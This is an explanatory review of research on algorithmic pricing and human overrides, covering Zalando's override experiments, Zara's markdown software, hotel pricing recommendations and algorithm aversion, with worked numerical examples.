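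Chen, Hu and Li take the correlation between prices as given. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show that the algorithms can create it. In their model, each firm starts with random prices, independent of the others, then repeatedly fits a line to its own history and charges the best price on that line. If the firms start with similar prices, all above or all below the competitive price, their prices tend to move in the same direction, which creates a lasting correlation. In the limiting case, two firms start from the same average price with hardly any variation. With the demand above, they would end up at 45 if they started around 25, and would stay around 35 if they started there. The tendency also appeared in simulations based on the Boston rental market, with curved demand and products that differed in cost.

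Price matching does not help against this kind of drift. If both firms charge 45, the cap equals the proposed price and changes nothing, although either firm could raise its revenue from 2,025 to about 2,278 by cutting its price to 33.75. Continued experimentation may work better. Baek and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and colleagues, in which prices return to the competitive level if each firm keeps making small random price changes independently of its rivals.

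### A demand model of the wrong shape

Sellers often use a demand model they know is too simple. In *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, Nambiar, Wang and Simchi-Levi write that sellers may be unsure how product features and economic conditions affect demand, or may want a model that is easy to analyse. Chen, Hu and Li study a firm without competitors that has tried a series of evenly spaced prices and fits a straight line to curved demand. As sales accumulate, the firm estimates the line more precisely, but its price settles at the wrong level.

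A manager can set the proposed limit without a demand model. The manager finds which of the prices already tried earned the most profit, then uses the next lower tried price as a floor and the next higher one as a ceiling.

Suppose true demand is 200 · e^(−p/20), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. With a unit cost of 10, the best price is again 30. The firm has tried prices of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The few sales at high prices flatten the fitted line to about 92.4 − 1.12p, so the algorithm proposes 46. The best of the tried prices was 30, so the manager's limits are 20 and 40, and the firm charges 40. Profit is 812, compared with 720 at the proposed price and a maximum of 893. The manager would have done better to ignore the algorithm and charge 30. The algorithm is more useful when the best price lies between two that the firm has tried.

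The limits are sure not to reduce profit if the true best price lies between them, which it will with enough observations at each price. With few observations, a lucky week can make the wrong price look best. Spacing the tried prices more closely gives tighter limits but makes this mistake more likely. Keeping the paper's guarantee when the gap between prices is halved takes about 16 times as many observations at each price. A manager can also base a range on experience. In Chen's example, the algorithm proposes a 10% increase, but the manager believes the price should rise by 3% to 7%, so the firm raises it by 7%. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the manager's belief is.

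The limits may also fail to rule out a wrong price proposed by the algorithm. In the paper's illustration, the best price is 4 and the algorithm proposes about 5.05, which the manager's range of 4 to 6 allows.

Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, give a reason to doubt that a wrong model needs a manager's limit. Their seller repeatedly tests small changes around its current price, as much pricing software does, fits a line to the results, and moves to the best price on that line. A line fitted to two nearby prices follows the local slope of the true curve, even if it is badly wrong elsewhere. In the example above, with very small test changes and no random noise, the price would go from 46 to 38, then 34, then 32, halving its distance from 30 each time. Besbes and Zeevi study revenue rather than profit, and prove that prices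 approach the best one under fairly general conditions.

The lasting error in Chen, Hu and Li's example comes from fitting one line to widely spread prices and never updating it. A firm that keeps testing near its current price can correct this error without a cap. But Besbes and Zeevi's result assumes a single seller and a fixed demand curve, and it fails if the model is too rigid. With only one adjustable number, prices can settle at the wrong level or swing back and forth, and the seller may mistake the swings for changes in the market.

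### Errors in the data

When Chen, Hu and Li study faulty records, they analyse predictions from linear regression rather than prices. Suppose 10% of a shop's sales records each overstate sales by 60 units, perhaps because someone entered wholesale orders as retail sales. If these errors are unrelated to everything else in the data, the forecasts will be 6 units too high, no matter how many records the shop collects.

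A manager who knows that true demand never exceeds 35 units can cap the forecast. A cap of 41 or more would never change the forecast. Any cap between 29 and 41 improves some forecasts and makes none worse, so the manager can set it up to 6 units below the highest true demand without doing harm. The manager has more leeway when the contamination is worse.

A wrong demand forecast does not always justify a price cap. If the forecast is 6 units too high at every price, the firm in the first example estimates demand as 106 − 2p instead of 100 − 2p. It charges 31.50 instead of 30, which costs it only 4.50 in profit. The loss is much greater if the errors affect some prices more than others. Suppose the firm tests prices of 28 and 32 and sells 44 and 36 units, but its records show 42 units sold at the higher price. The fitted line is then 58 − 0.5p, and the algorithm proposes a price of 63, at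 which nobody buys. A cap of 33 would reduce the lost profit from 800 to 18. Small tests near the current price protect a firm against a demand model of the wrong shape, but they magnify the effect of errors in the records, so a firm that relies on them benefits more from a cap.

The algorithm can also receive a wrong input when it sets a price, such as a mistyped oil price at a petrol company. A limit on the output would catch the worst results even if the model were perfect. However, the paper's theorem for this case does not prove this, because two of its assumptions contradict each other. One implies that input errors never change the prediction, and the other requires that they sometimes do.

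### More than one product and more than one period

The basic comparison between a cap and a proposal works for any algorithm, since it requires only a profit curve with a single peak, but it does not carry over to several products. Suppose a company sells two similar products with no unit costs, and demand for each is 90 − 2p + p′, where p′ is now the price of the other product. The best price for both is 45, which brings in 4,050. If the algorithm proposes 50 and 65, revenue is 3,400. A manager who caps the first product at 45, its best price, reduces revenue to 3,250. The second product is still priced far too high, and the lower price of the first cuts the second's sales from 10 units to 5.

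A manager therefore needs to see how a limit affects the whole range. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a tool for this. Planners can change a single price by hand and immediately see the predicted volume, revenue and margin across the portfolio, including sales that move between products. They use it to account for factors the model leaves out, such as relationships with retailers or a competitor's recent move. The predictions come from the same model, so planners can use them to see the side effects of a manual change but not to detect errors in the model.

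Chen, Hu and Li also treat the data as given, but a binding cap changes which prices the firm collects sales data on. Maxime Cohen, Liting Chen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang include this effect in a later model of managers who can override recommended prices, summarised in *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) by the consultancy Charles River Associates. They find that a manager and an algorithm together can do better than either alone, but only if the manager's judgement is not too biased and differs enough from the algorithm's to improve its learning. Early interventions are valuable mainly for what the algorithm learns from them, and later ones for correcting its errors. This qualifies the earlier result about fixed caps, because an intervention that stops being useful once the algorithm has learned the best price may have helped it learn that price sooner.

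## What manager overrides do to sales and profit

To measure whether its managers improve on the software, a firm can block some of their overrides at random and compare the results. Huelden and colleagues ran two such experiments at Zalando, on prices outside sales campaigns.

### How Zalando's managers override prices

Zalando sets these prices in default mode. Category managers propose overrides, which can only lower the price. These managers are fashion specialists who each look after part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals in large batches. At the time of the experiments, overrides accounted for about 7% of daily price observations, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Overridden products therefore earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as other products. Managers may pick products that are already selling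 badly, so this does not show that overrides reduce profit.

Category managers may spot a new trend before it appears in the sales data. However, they apply the same discount in every country, while the software sets a separate one for each. Setting separate discounts would be a lot of work for managers, because the average product category contains about 39,000 products.

Suppose a jacket has a full price of 50 and costs the firm 10. Demand at price p is 140 − 2p in Germany and 100 − 2p in Italy, so the software charges 40 in Germany and 30 in Italy. A manager correctly sees that Italian demand has fallen to 80 − 2p, which makes 25 the best price there, and sets a 50% discount. Profit in Italy rises from 400 to 450, but the same discount in Germany cuts profit there from 1,800 to 1,350.

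Physical retailers similarly tend to charge nearly the same prices in all their stores. *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017) estimates that the median chain in its data gives up $16 million of profit a year by doing so.

### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

To limit the risk, Zalando began with a pilot on overrides that its own forecasts rated poorly. The company compared the profit margins it predicted at the two prices, in effect giving each override a score:

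score = predicted margin at the manager's price − predicted margin at the software's price

The pilot used the bottom half of this ranking, 32,897 products in 12 countries, or 124,923 product-country pairs. For 15 days, the company blocked the overrides in a treatment group and let them through in a control group. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not change their behaviour because of it.

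Assigning each product to a group separately would have distorted the results, because similar products compete for the same customers. Suppose demand for each of two pairs of boots is 90 − 2p + p′, where p′ is the price of the other pair, and managers have overridden both prices, cutting them from 36 to 30. If the company blocks the override on one pair only, it sells 48 of that pair and 66 of the other, so blocking appears to reduce sales by 27% when the two are compared. If it blocks both, sales of each fall by 10%, from 60 to 54.

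Huelden and colleagues therefore sorted the products into 5,593 clusters of similar items and randomised whole clusters, so that most switching would happen inside a cluster. They arranged the clusters in sets of 32 with similar recent revenue and put 16 from each set in each group. They then compared how results in the two groups had changed since the two weeks before the experiment, a method called difference-in-differences.

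Blocking the overrides raised prices by about 36% on average. Huelden and colleagues give 30% because they read a log difference of 0.305 as a percentage. Units sold fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, while profit rose by 237%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 178% to 295%. Prices also varied more between countries, as the jacket example would suggest. Blocking an override removed both the deep discount and its uniformity across countries, so the pilot cannot show how much harm each did.

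### How profit can rise by 237% while revenue falls

A large percentage rise in profit can be a small amount of money if profit was low to begin with. Suppose a shop pays 30 for each unit and sells 100 units at a manager's override price of 32, for a profit of 200. At the software's price of 42, it sells 40 units. Revenue falls by almost half, but profit rises by 140%, to 480. The extra 280 is less than 9% of the original revenue.

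Huelden and colleagues do not publish profits in euros. They calculate the percentage as:

(profit without overrides − profit with overrides) / |profit with overrides|

The vertical bars make the base positive, so a rise from 100 to 337 counts as a 237% increase, and so does a move from a loss of 100 to a profit of 137.

Zalando's result may have been closer to a move from loss to profit. The researchers split the pilot into two halves by score and found that, with overrides in place, one half made a profit and the other a loss. Their percentages imply that this baseline profit or loss was about eight times as large in the lower-scoring half. If that half lost money, as its scores suggest, the products in the pilot lost money overall when managers set their prices.

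The split was also the first test of the ranking. Blocking raised profit in both halves, but the gain was 58% smaller in the half with better scores.

### Blocking every override

Zalando's main experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time the company blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its score. Managers had proposed and approved overrides for around 7% of the product-country pairs.

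| Effect of blocking overrides | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, low-scoring overrides only | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% (178% to 295%) |
| Main experiment, all overridden products | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13% (−29% to +4%) |
| Main experiment, lower-scoring half | +15% | −27% | −21% | +11% (−9% to +30%) |
| Main experiment, higher-scoring half | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% (−54% to −11%) |
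| Main experiment, whole assortment | −0.3% | −6% | −4% | −4% (−9% to +2%) |

Blocking all the overrides clearly reduced revenue from the products concerned, but its effect on their profit could have been anything from a large loss to a small gain. Blocking only the higher-scoring half cut profit by about a third, so those overrides had been making the company money. The profit effects of blocking each half differed by 43 points. Huelden and colleagues do not publish a test of this gap, but if the two estimates were independent, it would be nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

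The evidence against low-scoring overrides is weaker than the pilot suggested. Huelden and colleagues attribute the unclear result for the lower half of the ranking to the smaller sample, but sample size is only part of the explanation. The pilot drew on the same part of the ranking, yet its gain of 237% is far outside the main experiment's range of −9% to +30%. The pilot's overrides had cut prices much more deeply, and the profit they started from may have been closer to zero. Another firm that blocks its lowest-scoring overrides should not expect a gain as large as the pilot's.

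The difference-in-differences estimate is that blocking all overrides cut profit on the affected products by 13%. Comparing the treatment and control groups only on the days of the experiment gives an estimated cut of 30%, which is just statistically significant. That figure is larger because the treatment products had already earned 22% less than the control products before the experiment.

Across the whole assortment, prices fell very slightly when the company blocked the overrides. Huelden and colleagues believe that the software made up for the missing discounts by cutting other prices, because it balances the overall price level. An override may therefore partly move a discount from one product to another, and the results for overridden products alone do not show its full effect on the company.

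*Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary on Tobias Huelden's website, concludes that a company does best by combining the software with selected overrides. The experiments support this, but Zalando split the overrides at the median for convenience, so the most profitable cut-off could be higher or lower.

### Unsold stock and later sales

Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount, because the shop still has to clear any unsold goods. In the example where the shop pays 30 per unit, the override sells all 100 units for a profit of 200, while the software's price makes 480 but leaves 60 units unsold. If the shop later clears those units at 28 each, it loses 120 on them, and its total profit of 360 is still more than the override's. At 25 each, it loses 300, and its total profit of 180 is less than the override's. The break-even clearance price is about 25.33.

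Zalando's category managers told the researchers that they often deepen a discount because a product is overstocked. A two-week profit figure that ignores leftover stock makes blocking such overrides look better than it is. It therefore overstates the pilot's gain and understates the loss from blocking high-scoring overrides in the main experiment. A short experiment may also err in the other direction, because some customers who buy at a deep discount would have paid more a few weeks later, and their purchases are counted as extra sales.

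In 2023 and 2024, Birr and colleagues compared Zalando's new system for choosing discounts in sales campaigns with the previous method, in which managers modified the old algorithm's discounts by hand. The new system values each unsold unit at the average profit per unit that the company expects over the following months. Over 23 tests in 12 countries, each lasting 4 to 10 days, it raised profit by 6% (95% interval 0.8% to 11.0%). Units sold, after returns, hardly changed, so leftover stock is unlikely to explain the gain. But the new system replaced both the old algorithm and the manual changes, so the tests cannot separate the effects of replacing each.

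### Price discretion at a pharmacy chain

Zalando's managers could only cut prices, but in a trial at a Chinese pharmacy chain, store managers could move prices in either direction and tended to raise them. Xinyu Liang, Iris Wang and Jun Li describe the trial in *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024). The chain's headquarters normally used quantitative tools and past sales to set the same prices for all its stores. From September to December 2018, it let the managers of ten stores set prices for 48 non-prescription drugs between a minimum and a maximum. The managers earned a commission on their store's revenue, so they had a reason to seek the price that maximised it.

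The researchers compared these drugs with others in the same stores whose prices headquarters still set. They matched drugs by broad medical use, price and sales, but left out close substitutes for the same reason Zalando randomised clusters. The final sample had 71 drug-store pairs where managers had discretion and 67 where they did not. Matching is weaker than random assignment because the two sets of drugs may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

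Managers did little for two months. In November and December they raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7%, and units sold fell by an estimated 7.5% and revenue by an estimated 28.7%. These estimates are inconsistent, since selling 7.5% fewer units at a 5.7% higher price should reduce revenue by only about 2%. Each figure comes from a separate regression, and the discrepancy may come from how the regressions treat days when a store sold none of a drug.

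It matters which figure is right because the researchers measured revenue, not profit. If units fell by 7.5%, the higher price would have increased profit on any drug whose margin was below about 70% of its price. If revenue fell by 28.7%, profit would have dropped on any drug whose margin was above about 12%. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that managers lost the company money than that they raised prices and sold less.

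Managers with less than about 80 months at the company made the largest price increases, and their revenue fell. More experienced managers did not change prices significantly and had no significant losses. Similarly, prices rose and revenue fell at stores with ten or fewer rival pharmacies within a kilometre, but not at stores with more. The trial included only ten stores, so each group contains just a few managers, and other differences between the stores could explain the results.

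Liang, Wang and Li followed the trial with three online experiments. In the first, 190 participants set prices for four products and earned a bonus based on revenue. They raised prices by an average of 3.6% when they could see information about competitors and price sensitivity, and by 5.6% when they had to click and wait for it. In another, 95 participants priced the same product 20 times and saw the resulting sales after every round. Their prices gradually moved towards the best one. In the last, 99 participants said which products they would reprice first, and they favoured expensive ones, as the store managers had.

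The participants were not pricing managers and earned less than two dollars each. Still, the second experiment suggests that practice with feedback improves pricing, which could not be established from the small number of stores. In Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024), Wang suggests labelling price-sensitive products so that managers know where an increase is risky. She also says that letting managers decide "without any constraints almost always leads to worse outcomes". However, the pharmacy managers did have price limits, and evidence from American car loans is more favourable to discretion.

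### Car loans and car sales

Car dealers in the United States often arrange their customers' loans. The lender quotes an interest rate, and the dealer can negotiate a different one within limits. Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, studied more than 2.1 million loan applications that one lender approved, starting in January 2009. Where the manufacturer was not subsidising the rate, dealers changed it about 60% of the time, raising it more often than they cut it.

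To value these changes, Phillips and colleagues had to estimate how customers would have reacted to other rates. The raw data are misleading because a good negotiator charges higher rates to customers who will accept them, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The researchers corrected for this using the rates on similar loans in other regions, which almost tripled the estimated price sensitivity of the safest borrowers. With the corrected estimates, they calculated that the lender's profit would have been 9% to 11% lower without the dealers' adjustments.

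They then calculated the most profitable rate for each loan from the lender's own data. Over the last 12 months of the period, these rates would have raised expected profit per application by 20%, from $2,626 to $3,150. Adding the dealers' adjustments would have raised it to $3,167, but the extra $17 is well within the margin of error. Dealers' discretion therefore increased profit substantially when the central rates were poor, but added almost nothing once the lender had optimised them.

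This comparison is a calculation, and no customer saw the optimised rates. The researchers judged those rates with a demand model much like the one used to choose them, which tends to make the rates look better than they are. They also assumed that dealers would adjust the new rates by the same amounts as the old ones, but a dealer who started from a better rate might have made fewer and better changes.

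Dealers' incentives also affected the results. Dealers raised rates for the safest borrowers by 14% on average, which accounted for more than 90% of the lender's gain from discretion. They cut rates for the riskiest borrowers by 6%, which reduced the lender's profit on those loans by about 2%. Only the lender bore the cost of defaults.

In face-to-face selling, discretion over price may also help to close a sale, even if it doesn't lead to a better price. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selling the Haggle*, studied a Chinese carmaker that ended negotiation on one model in October 2024, while the same salespeople kept negotiating over the others. In the following month, sales of that model were 11.8% lower than the researchers estimated they would otherwise have been, and dealers' total sales were 8.5% lower. Sales fell even at dealers where the fixed price was below the old average. Salespeople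 who worked on commission seem to have steered customers towards cars they could still discount. Online shops such as Zalando don't have salespeople who negotiate with customers, so the study provides little evidence about overrides there.

### Conditions that make overrides pay

An override can help more when the price it replaces is poor, as the lender's rates were, or when the manager has information that is missing from the data. In a field experiment described in George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha let merchants at a car parts retailer override the software's decisions about what to stock. The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, where past data are a poor guide. Overrides may also help with unusual deals. At an aluminium retailer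 studied in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, salespeople did better than a model of their own pricing on complex or unusual quotes.

Zalando's ranking uses the company's own forecasts, so if the optimiser has already chosen the best price according to those forecasts, no override should score higher. Some may do so because the optimiser works within limits. Suppose demand for a product with a unit cost of 10 falls from 140 − 2p to 100 − 2p, so the best price drops from 40 to 30, but a 10% cap on weekly changes keeps the software at 36. A manager who knows that the fall is real can go straight to 30 and raise profit from 728 to 800. If the fall is only an error in the data, the same override cuts profit from 1,768 to 1,600. The deeper discount is already the best price according to the forecast, but the manager's evidence is needed to show that it is safe to go past the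 cap. Huelden and colleagues believe that this explains why some overrides did so well, but they did not test it.

A firm that blocks low-scoring overrides risks blocking some good ones. If a manager knows something that contradicts the forecast, the override will score badly even when it is right. In the experiments, low-scoring overrides did harm or made little difference on average, but some of them may have been very good. A firm could check by letting through a random sample of low-scoring overrides and measuring what they earn over a period long enough to include the clearance of unsold stock.

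The scope of an override also has to match the reason for it. In the jacket example, the manager was right about Italy, but applying the discount in Germany as well turned a gain of 50 into a loss of 400.

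## Why managers reject price recommendations

Many rejected recommendations have little to do with news about the market. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions a consumer electronics company whose staff were still overriding its stock software more than 80% of the time after a year. A firm has to know why its managers reject recommendations before it can decide whether to change the software, the managers' pay or nothing at all.

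### Possible reasons

Managers have the best reason to reject a recommendation when they have relevant information that the software lacks. Their incentives may also differ from the firm's goal for the software. A manager who earns commission on revenue will prefer a lower price than profit-maximising software would recommend. The software's supplier can also have its own interests. Kim (2020) estimated that Airbnb's price suggestions often reduced hosts' profit, possibly because they served the platform. However, *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* reports that hosts who adopted Smart Pricing charged 5.7% less per night on average but earned 8.6% more revenue a day. Those averages imply about 15% more nights sold, so a typical host's profit would have fallen only if each extra night cost the host more than about 57% of the old nightly rate.

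Some managers may override price recommendations to protect their jobs. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker whose employer cannot observe skill directly. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, any override would prove skill. Less skilled workers therefore override it too, even when their own judgement is less accurate than the algorithm.

People can come to distrust an algorithm after seeing it make a single mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Many participants avoided the algorithm even after watching it forecast better than a person.

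The remaining reasons are habit, limited attention and the effort of changing a price, which can keep managers from following a recommendation even when they don't object to it. A single override rarely shows why the manager made it, because a manager who cuts a price may have heard about a rival's sale or may cut prices every January. Researchers therefore look for patterns in when managers override.

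### Clearance sales at Zara

The Spanish fashion retailer Zara holds clearance sales of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country decides the markdowns, usually every week. Under company rules, the manager must give similar items with the same regular price, such as all basic tops at €19.95, the same markdown, and can't raise prices during the sale. If the manager cuts those tops to €14.95, they join the tops already at that price, and all of them share one price until the sale ends. The manager makes a separate decision for each such set of items, called a price category.

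Before Zara had pricing software, managers worked from a weekly report on stock and sales, which showed how long each category's stock would last at the current rate of sale. They usually cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale period, or if they wanted to merge two categories to have fewer prices to set. They generally aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

The software, which Zara tested in 2008 and then introduced country by country, recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. These prices can leave stock unsold. Suppose a shop has 60 coats left and demand for the rest of the sale is 100 − 2p, where p is the price. At a price of 25, it sells 50 coats and takes in 1,250. To sell all 60, it has to charge 20, which brings in only 1,200. Clearing the stock is better only if disposing of the ten leftover coats would cost more than 5 each.

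In Zara's 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily, but many did not.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had data on seven sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013, with 374,366 observations of price categories in 20 groups of women's clothing. To explain the overrides, they used the winter 2010 sale, which covered 56 countries. They counted a manager as adhering only if the final price exactly matched the recommendation. They also measured the size of each deviation:

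deviation = |manager's price − recommended price| / recommended price

A manager who charged 27 when the recommended price was 30 deviated by 10%. The exact-match measure counts a one-cent difference as a rejection, and it counts a matching price as adherence even if the manager would have chosen that price anyway.

| Winter 2010 sale | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
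| Manager charged the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Manager charged less | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Manager charged more | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Change in the chance of an override for each extra week the stock would last | +0.9 points | +1.0 points |
| Change in the chance of an override for each extra price category in the group | +2.6 points | −1.5 points |

Managers often cut the price even though the software recommended no change. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the managers' median markdown was about 20%.

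The effect of stock fits the old rule. Managers were about five percentage points more likely to override the price of a category if its stock would last five weeks longer than another's, and their deviations were also larger. When they overrode the software, they typically used one fewer price category than it recommended, which is consistent with them still merging categories to simplify their work.

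Having more prices to set led managers of Zara's own stores, who worked together at headquarters in Spain, to override the software more often. It led franchise managers, who worked at separate companies, to override it slightly less often. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers may have seen the software as a tool for harder problems, while comparison with colleagues may have discouraged managers at headquarters from handing over control. Limited attention can therefore make a manager fall back on a familiar rule or accept whatever the software proposes.

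These are correlations, so other explanations are possible. Managers may have known reasons for slow sales in some categories that were missing from the software's data. Different incentives are a less likely explanation, since Zara rewarded managers for the same revenue that the software was maximising. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that they cannot prove from their data which psychological bias was responsible.

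### Feedback on revenue

Zara tried to draw managers' attention from stock to revenue by changing the software's display. In summer 2011 it added a measure of revenue so far:

Y = 100 × clearance revenue / value of the initial stock at regular prices

If a group of clothes was worth €10,000 at regular prices and had brought in €4,500, Y was 45. A manager could not easily tell whether that was good, so in summer 2012 Zara added the manager's own Y for the same group in the same week of the previous year.

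Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca estimated the displays' effect on franchise managers by comparing changes in those managers' adherence with changes among the managers of Zara's own stores. The first display raised adherence by only one or two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The second raised it by about 9.5 points, a large gain for a group that had started at 46.4%. This suggests the second display did more than remind managers that the software existed, since the first would have done that too.

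After the second display, adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had adhered least and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had adhered most. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) highlights the gain among those who used to override most. Part of the contrast is probably regression to the mean, since people with unusually low scores in one period tend to score higher in the next, and people with unusually high scores tend to score lower. Adherence in the top quarter also fell by 16 points after the first display, which had no clear effect on average. Regression to the mean does not explain the overall gain of 9.5 points.

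Zara introduced each display everywhere at once, so there was no randomised control group. The managers of its own stores also saw the displays and had helped to design them. If the displays raised these managers' adherence too, comparing them with franchise managers understates the effect on franchises. Revenue measured by Y was generally higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but other changes over those three years could have contributed.

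### Hotel managers who rarely change prices

At Zara, managers often changed prices that the software would have left alone. The hotel managers studied in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) often kept prices that the software would have changed. The data came from a European supplier of pricing software and cover nine hotels, mostly family-run and with about 50 rooms each, over about 14 months. They include nearly six million daily observations of recommended and actual prices, and about 60,000 bookings.

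The software recommends prices but doesn't set them. It changed its recommendation for a given room and arrival date about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every 35 days. When they made changes depended on their working week. One manager made 47% of their price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Wednesdays or Sundays.

Managers can accept recommendations on the dashboard with one click, but have to open another screen to type in a different price. For their main analysis, Garcia and colleagues used about two million observations in which the previous price had matched the recommendation. Managers copied the recommended price exactly in 84% of the changes they made, and in 95% of changes when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. When they typed in their own price, they moved it by only 0.72% on average for every 1% that the recommendation had moved.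 They seem to have expected the recommended changes to be too large.

### Why the supplier would exaggerate

Suppose a hotel charges 30 for a room and the most profitable price rises to 32. With the cost and price sensitivity from the earlier examples, keeping the price at 30 reduces profit by 8. If dealing with the price would take time that the manager values at 10, it makes sense to leave the price unchanged.

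The supplier doesn't bear the manager's effort. It charges the hotel a fixed fee but advertises the extra revenue its clients earn, so it wants every worthwhile change to go through. If it recommends 33 and the manager believes it, leaving the price at 30 seems to lose 18, so the manager accepts. The hotel then loses only 2 by charging slightly too much, instead of the 8 it would have lost at 30. The supplier is better off, but the manager has spent effort worth 10 to gain 6 in profit.

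Managers who learn that the software's supplier exaggerates price changes will discount its advice, but the final price can still be wrong. Suppose the supplier exaggerates every change by 20%. If the best price rises from 30 to 36, the software recommends 37.20. A manager can work out that 36 would be better, but copying 37.20 loses only 2.88. If typing in 36 would take more than 2.88 worth of extra effort, the manager copies 37.20 despite knowing it is too high. Price cuts go too deep for the same reason.

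The supplier cannot easily return to honest advice. Managers expect exaggeration, so they would take an honest recommendation of 36 to mean 35 and would change prices less often. But if the supplier exaggerates more, managers who copy the recommendation charge a price that is further off. In the model, the supplier exaggerates to the point where these two effects balance.

Garcia and colleagues turn this into a structural model, which describes each decision mathematically so that they can estimate hidden quantities from observed behaviour. The best price change has three independent parts:

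best change = x + y + z

The software uses x to recommend a price change of x/λ, which exaggerates x when λ is below 1. The manager learns y, perhaps that the hotel's chef is on leave, only by considering the price, and learns z only by thinking harder. Each step takes effort, and the amount varies from day to day. A manager who doesn't consider the price keeps the old one. A manager who has learned y can either copy the recommendation or learn z as well and set a price that combines x, y and z.

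The researchers had no access to the algorithm, so they simulated the model with different values until it reproduced seven features of the data, including how often managers changed prices and how often they copied the recommendation. They also required that the supplier could not gain by exaggerating slightly more or less. Across all hotels, λ was 0.83, so the software exaggerated changes by a factor of about 1.2. The estimates for individual hotels imply factors from about 1.1 to 1.7, a wider range than the 1.05 to 1.5 in the paper's introduction.

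Dividing 1 by the observed response of 0.72 gives a factor of 1.39, which is too high. Typing in a price takes effort, so managers do it mainly when their own information contradicts the recommendation, and those cases make the advice look more exaggerated than it is.

### What full automation would gain

Garcia and colleagues compared each hotel's loss from wrong prices with the loss it would have had if it never changed a price. With managers in charge, the hotels avoided only about 1% to 3% of the loss from never changing prices, or less after counting the managers' effort. The model predicts that full automation would avoid between 4% and 36%, depending on the hotel.

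These figures are percentages of the loss avoided, so profit would rise by a much smaller percentage. If a hotel lost 5% of its potential profit by never changing its prices, avoiding 36% of that loss would recover 1.8% of potential profit, and avoiding 4% would recover 0.2%.

About 80% of the predicted gain from automation comes from more frequent price changes. Removing the exaggeration from price recommendations and making information cheaper to process contribute about 10% each. Automation would therefore be profitable even if the software's recommendations remained exaggerated.

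The prediction follows directly from how much the software knows. Under full automation, the share of the loss that remains is

(σ_y² + σ_z²) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + σ_z²)

where each σ² is the variance of one part of the best price change. In the hotel with the largest gain, the software knew about 36% of what moved the best price. In the one with the smallest gain it knew 4%. The managers could have found out the rest, but rarely thought it worth the effort.

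This calculation assumes that x is correct as far as it goes, so it leaves out errors from a faulty sales file or a badly estimated demand model, which full automation would carry directly into prices. It also assumes that the supplier shares the hotel's aim, that managers know exactly how much the software exaggerates, and that rivals do not respond. No hotel in the study switched to full automation.

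The exaggeration may not be deliberate, since an algorithm that overreacts to new data would produce similar advice. Garcia and colleagues also estimated a version in which the bias is a fixed feature of the software, and the predicted gains were similar, at 5% to 40%. The case for automation therefore depends more on managers' slowness than on the supplier's motives. The study did not estimate the effect of default mode, which could keep most of automation's speed and still let a manager act on news about the chef.

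### Letting people adjust the algorithm slightly

Managers who distrust an algorithm may accept it more readily if they keep some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking participants to forecast American pupils' results in a maths test. Participants received nine facts about each pupil and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

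In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. Both groups that could make changes also forecast more accurately than the group that could not, mainly because more of them used the model.

How much people could adjust the model made little difference to whether they chose it. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and was 68% when the limit was 2.

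The third experiment tested whether this acceptance lasted once people had used the model and seen its errors. Of those who had been able to adjust it in the first round, 30% chose to rely on it entirely in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not. Tighter limits also improved accuracy. People who chose to adjust by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, while those who chose to adjust freely were off by 20.3. People had partly selected their own groups, but those randomly offered the limited option were also more accurate as a whole.

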